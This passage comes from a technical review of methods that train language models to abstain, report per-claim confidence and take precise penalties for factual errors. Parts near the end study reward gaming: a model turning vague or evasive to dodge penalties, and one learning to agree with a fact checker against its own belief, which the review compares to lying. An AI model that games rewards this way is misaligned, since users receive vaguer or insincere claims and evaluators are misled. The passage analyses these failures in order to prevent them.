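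The first method, TruthRL, trains the model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The second leaves the model untrained and withholds its answer when repeated samples disagree in meaning. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained and 84.6% of those on which the second method abstained. TruthRL still gave fewer wrong answers, but because it was better at answering, not at choosing when to abstain.

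Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. This approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. For short answers, at least, a developer can teach facts during training and leave abstention to a separate confidence estimate.

A model can also use value estimates to abstain partway through a response. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) stop a response when its estimated value falls below the reward for abstaining. They train a small probe on the model's activations to predict, at every token, whether the final answer will be right. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, Phi-3 answered 16% correctly without abstaining. When it abandoned 90% of its attempts under this rule, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared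 with 34% for other stopping rules.

For the model that guesses Moreau's birth year, the value falls from 0.62 to 0.05 at "in". A threshold of 0.3 would stop the model before it wrote a year, even if no critic could tell 1943 from 1947. A useful system would then go back one word and end the sentence at "Lyon" rather than abandon the biography. It is unknown whether such a probe works on facts, because Davidov and colleagues tested only mathematics and the avoidance of toxic text.

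### Confidence for each claim

Instead of training the model to abstain, a developer can have it answer every question and state its confidence, and then hide the claims that fall below a chosen threshold. Che and colleagues recommend this as the remedy for collapse. In their experiments, a small readout of the model's activations supplied the confidence $c$. The reward for an answer with outcome $Y$, either 0 or 1, was

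$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2$$

The squared term, known as the Brier score, is best on average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. But used alone, it can reward wrong answers. If $\alpha=0$, a calibrated model with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.84, and could raise it to 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of zero. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 ensures that greater accuracy always raises the expected score. With $\alpha=2$, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80% of questions at the chosen threshold, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

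A biography needs a separate confidence for each claim. Wu and colleagues, whose PPO critic missed the mistakes in the solutions it evaluated, also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to state a confidence for each step of a math solution. They had first tried telling the model how much risk to accept, but it hardly adjusted its behavior and refused to answer too often, even when mistakes carried no penalty. In the later method, the model gives each step a confidence $p_i$, and training uses only whether the final answer is correct.

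The difficulty is to turn many confidences into one number $p$ that training can compare with one outcome. They tried two rules:

$$p=\prod_i p_i\qquad\text{or}\qquad p=\min_i p_i$$

If ten claims each have a confidence of 0.8, the product is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. That may be a sensible confidence for the whole response even if 0.8 is too high for most of the claims. Under the minimum rule, the response gets the same confidence only if at least one claim is at 11%, which encourages the model to identify its weakest claim.

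They tested both rules on the very hard problems in BeyondAIME and used GPT-5 to judge each claim. AUC, also called AUROC, measures how well the confidences separate correct claims from incorrect ones.

| Model | AUC | Calibration error | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.617 | 0.456 | 55.8% |
| Product | 0.741 | 0.311 | 49.7% |
| Minimum | 0.788 | 0.258 | 53.7% |

The model became much better at identifying its doubtful claims, but its claims did not become more accurate. This is encouraging evidence that a single outcome can teach a model something about where its errors are.

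However, the outcome does not directly identify the doubtful claim. If a ten-claim biography has a 5% chance of being free of errors, giving every claim 74% confidence satisfies the product rule. Under the minimum rule, the reward is the same whether the model gives 5% to "Lyon" or to "1947". Choosing the right claim presumably depends on information the model already has about its own uncertainty and on patterns across many responses.

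Wu and colleagues tested a model trained on mathematics to state one confidence for its whole answer, but they did not test claim-by-claim confidence on facts. On the obscure questions in SimpleQA, the model's AUC rose from 0.561 to 0.704 and its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, while its accuracy went from 6.2% to 5.8%. The improvement in calibration therefore carried over from mathematics to facts without any gain in knowledge.

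Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use a fact checker to train confidence on factual claims directly. Their model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasons about a question and then writes a list of claims with a confidence for each. After teaching it this format, they train it in two stages:

1. **Confidence.** A fact checker labels the claims, and a larger model corrects the confidences and the reasoning behind them without changing the claims. Preference training then teaches the model to prefer the corrected version.
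2. **Accuracy.** GRPO gives each well-formed response the reward $\sum_k(z_k-0.6)$, where $z_k$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. The update applies only to the tokens of the claims, so it does not directly train the confidences.

Under this reward, a claim is worth making only if its chance of being right exceeds 60%. A guessed birth year with a 5% chance of being right loses 0.55 on average, while a year the model gets right 90% of the time gains 0.30. Training therefore rewards leaving out a guess, even though every claim in a response still shares one score.

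The next table compares the result with the single-score method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The AUC columns compare the trained model with the original.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, single-score method | Accuracy, Liu and Wang | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
| Biography | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

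On biographies, the claims became far more accurate, but the confidences were no better at separating true claims from false ones. The accuracy comparison is also slightly uneven, because the new model lists its own claims, while the checker extracts the other model's claims from its text.

Liu and Wang also tried to train accuracy and confidence together with GRPO. About 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9, and AUC on FactBench reached only 0.620, even with groups of 16 responses. They give two reasons. As the model improved, correct claims came to outnumber incorrect ones, which favoured high confidence everywhere. The responses in a group also contained different claims, so differences in their rewards mostly reflected which claims were true rather than how well the confidences matched the claims' accuracy.

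Training confidence alone with GRPO still gave an AUC of only 0.602, compared with 0.648 for the preference pairs. The two responses in each pair made the same claims and differed only in their confidences and the reasoning about them. This is good evidence that more precise credit can help a model learn where to express doubt, though the precision came from a checker's labels and corrected examples, not from a critic.

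Luo and colleagues, whose tests of single-score rewards gave mixed results, take a similar approach without reinforcement learning. A fact checker labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it depends only on the reliable steps. The model learns from these examples to label its own reasoning and to leave doubtful material out of its answers.

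The combined score for accuracy and detail, averaged over five benchmarks, rose from 65.63 to 69.11 for Qwen3-8B and from 61.51 to 71.79 for Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained to refuse whole questions scored 30.24 and 24.17. These scores reflect the fact that a person who asks for Moreau's biography is better served by one without a birth year than by a refusal.

### Precise penalties and their side effects

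The best argument for precise penalties is that they spare the true text around an error. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) estimates how penalizing each token of a wrong mathematical solution affects the probability of right solutions. Many of the tokens that did the most harm when penalized were correct terms, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which right solutions also need. BALTO's results suggest the same for facts, since penalizing whole false claims worked less well than penalizing only the wrong words.

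Precise weights may also help a model learn where to hedge. In one example from *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026), a response wrongly lists rainforest precipitation as "Tap water", and the method gives the word "water" a larger penalty. In another, the model names Google as a search engine although the clues are insufficient, and "Google" gets a larger penalty. The model should hedge there even if Google were the right answer. The paper gives only four excerpts, so it is unclear how often the method places weights this well.

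A model can also avoid penalties by becoming vague. "Ada Moreau was born in the 1940s" is true, and it is much less likely to be wrong than an exact year. Suppose a true claim scores 1 and a false claim scores −1. A model that gets the year right 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.8 for giving it. If it always gets the decade right, it scores 1 for giving only that, so it learns to leave out a detail that it usually gets right. More precise credit would teach this habit faster. If a correct decade scored only 0.5, this model would do better to give the year, and only a model that was guessing the year would do better to give the decade.

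Vague answers can also distort the measurements. In Ren and colleagues' benchmark, a phrase such as "some people say" does not count as a clear statement, so a model can lower its rate of lying by becoming evasive. Che and colleagues warn that a language model judge may give credit for hedged text, which would weaken the incentive to report confidence correctly.

Omission is harder to judge because leaving out a guess is often right. The models that Luo and colleagues trained wrote final answers that were 56% to 63% shorter. Their combined scores rose, so the models had not simply discarded true claims along with false ones. But the score does not count true claims beyond a target number, so it may not reflect every true claim that was lost. Liu and Wang found that raising the penalty for each claim from 0.6 to 1.0 made their model overly cautious and reduced the share of relevant facts it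 covered. BALTO also left many responses with fewer claims. The honesty benchmark would not detect such losses because it counts only explicit falsehoods.

The most direct threat to honesty is that the model learns to agree with the checker against its own belief. Suppose the model answers 1943 when asked neutrally, but the checker relies on a website that gives 1947. A precise reward would penalize "1943" specifically. Training might change the model's belief, leaving it honest but wrong. Or it might change only what the model writes in biographies, and the model would still answer 1943 elsewhere. The second outcome is closer to lying, but the checker's scores would be the same in both cases.

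Indirect evidence suggests that training a model to treat a document as the authority can move its claims away from common knowledge. On ConFiQA, models trained with BALTO followed documents that contradict well-known facts more often than models trained with GRPO did. This is the right behavior when a user asks what a document says, and it is not a lie if the user understands the answer as a report of the document. It would be misleading if the model presented the document's error as fact.

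To find out which has happened, researchers could ask the model neutral questions about the same facts before and after training, and compare its answers with its claims in biographies. The evaluations of FSPO, FaithRL and BALTO compare responses with documents or reference answers, so they measure whether claims are supported or correct, not whether the model believes them.
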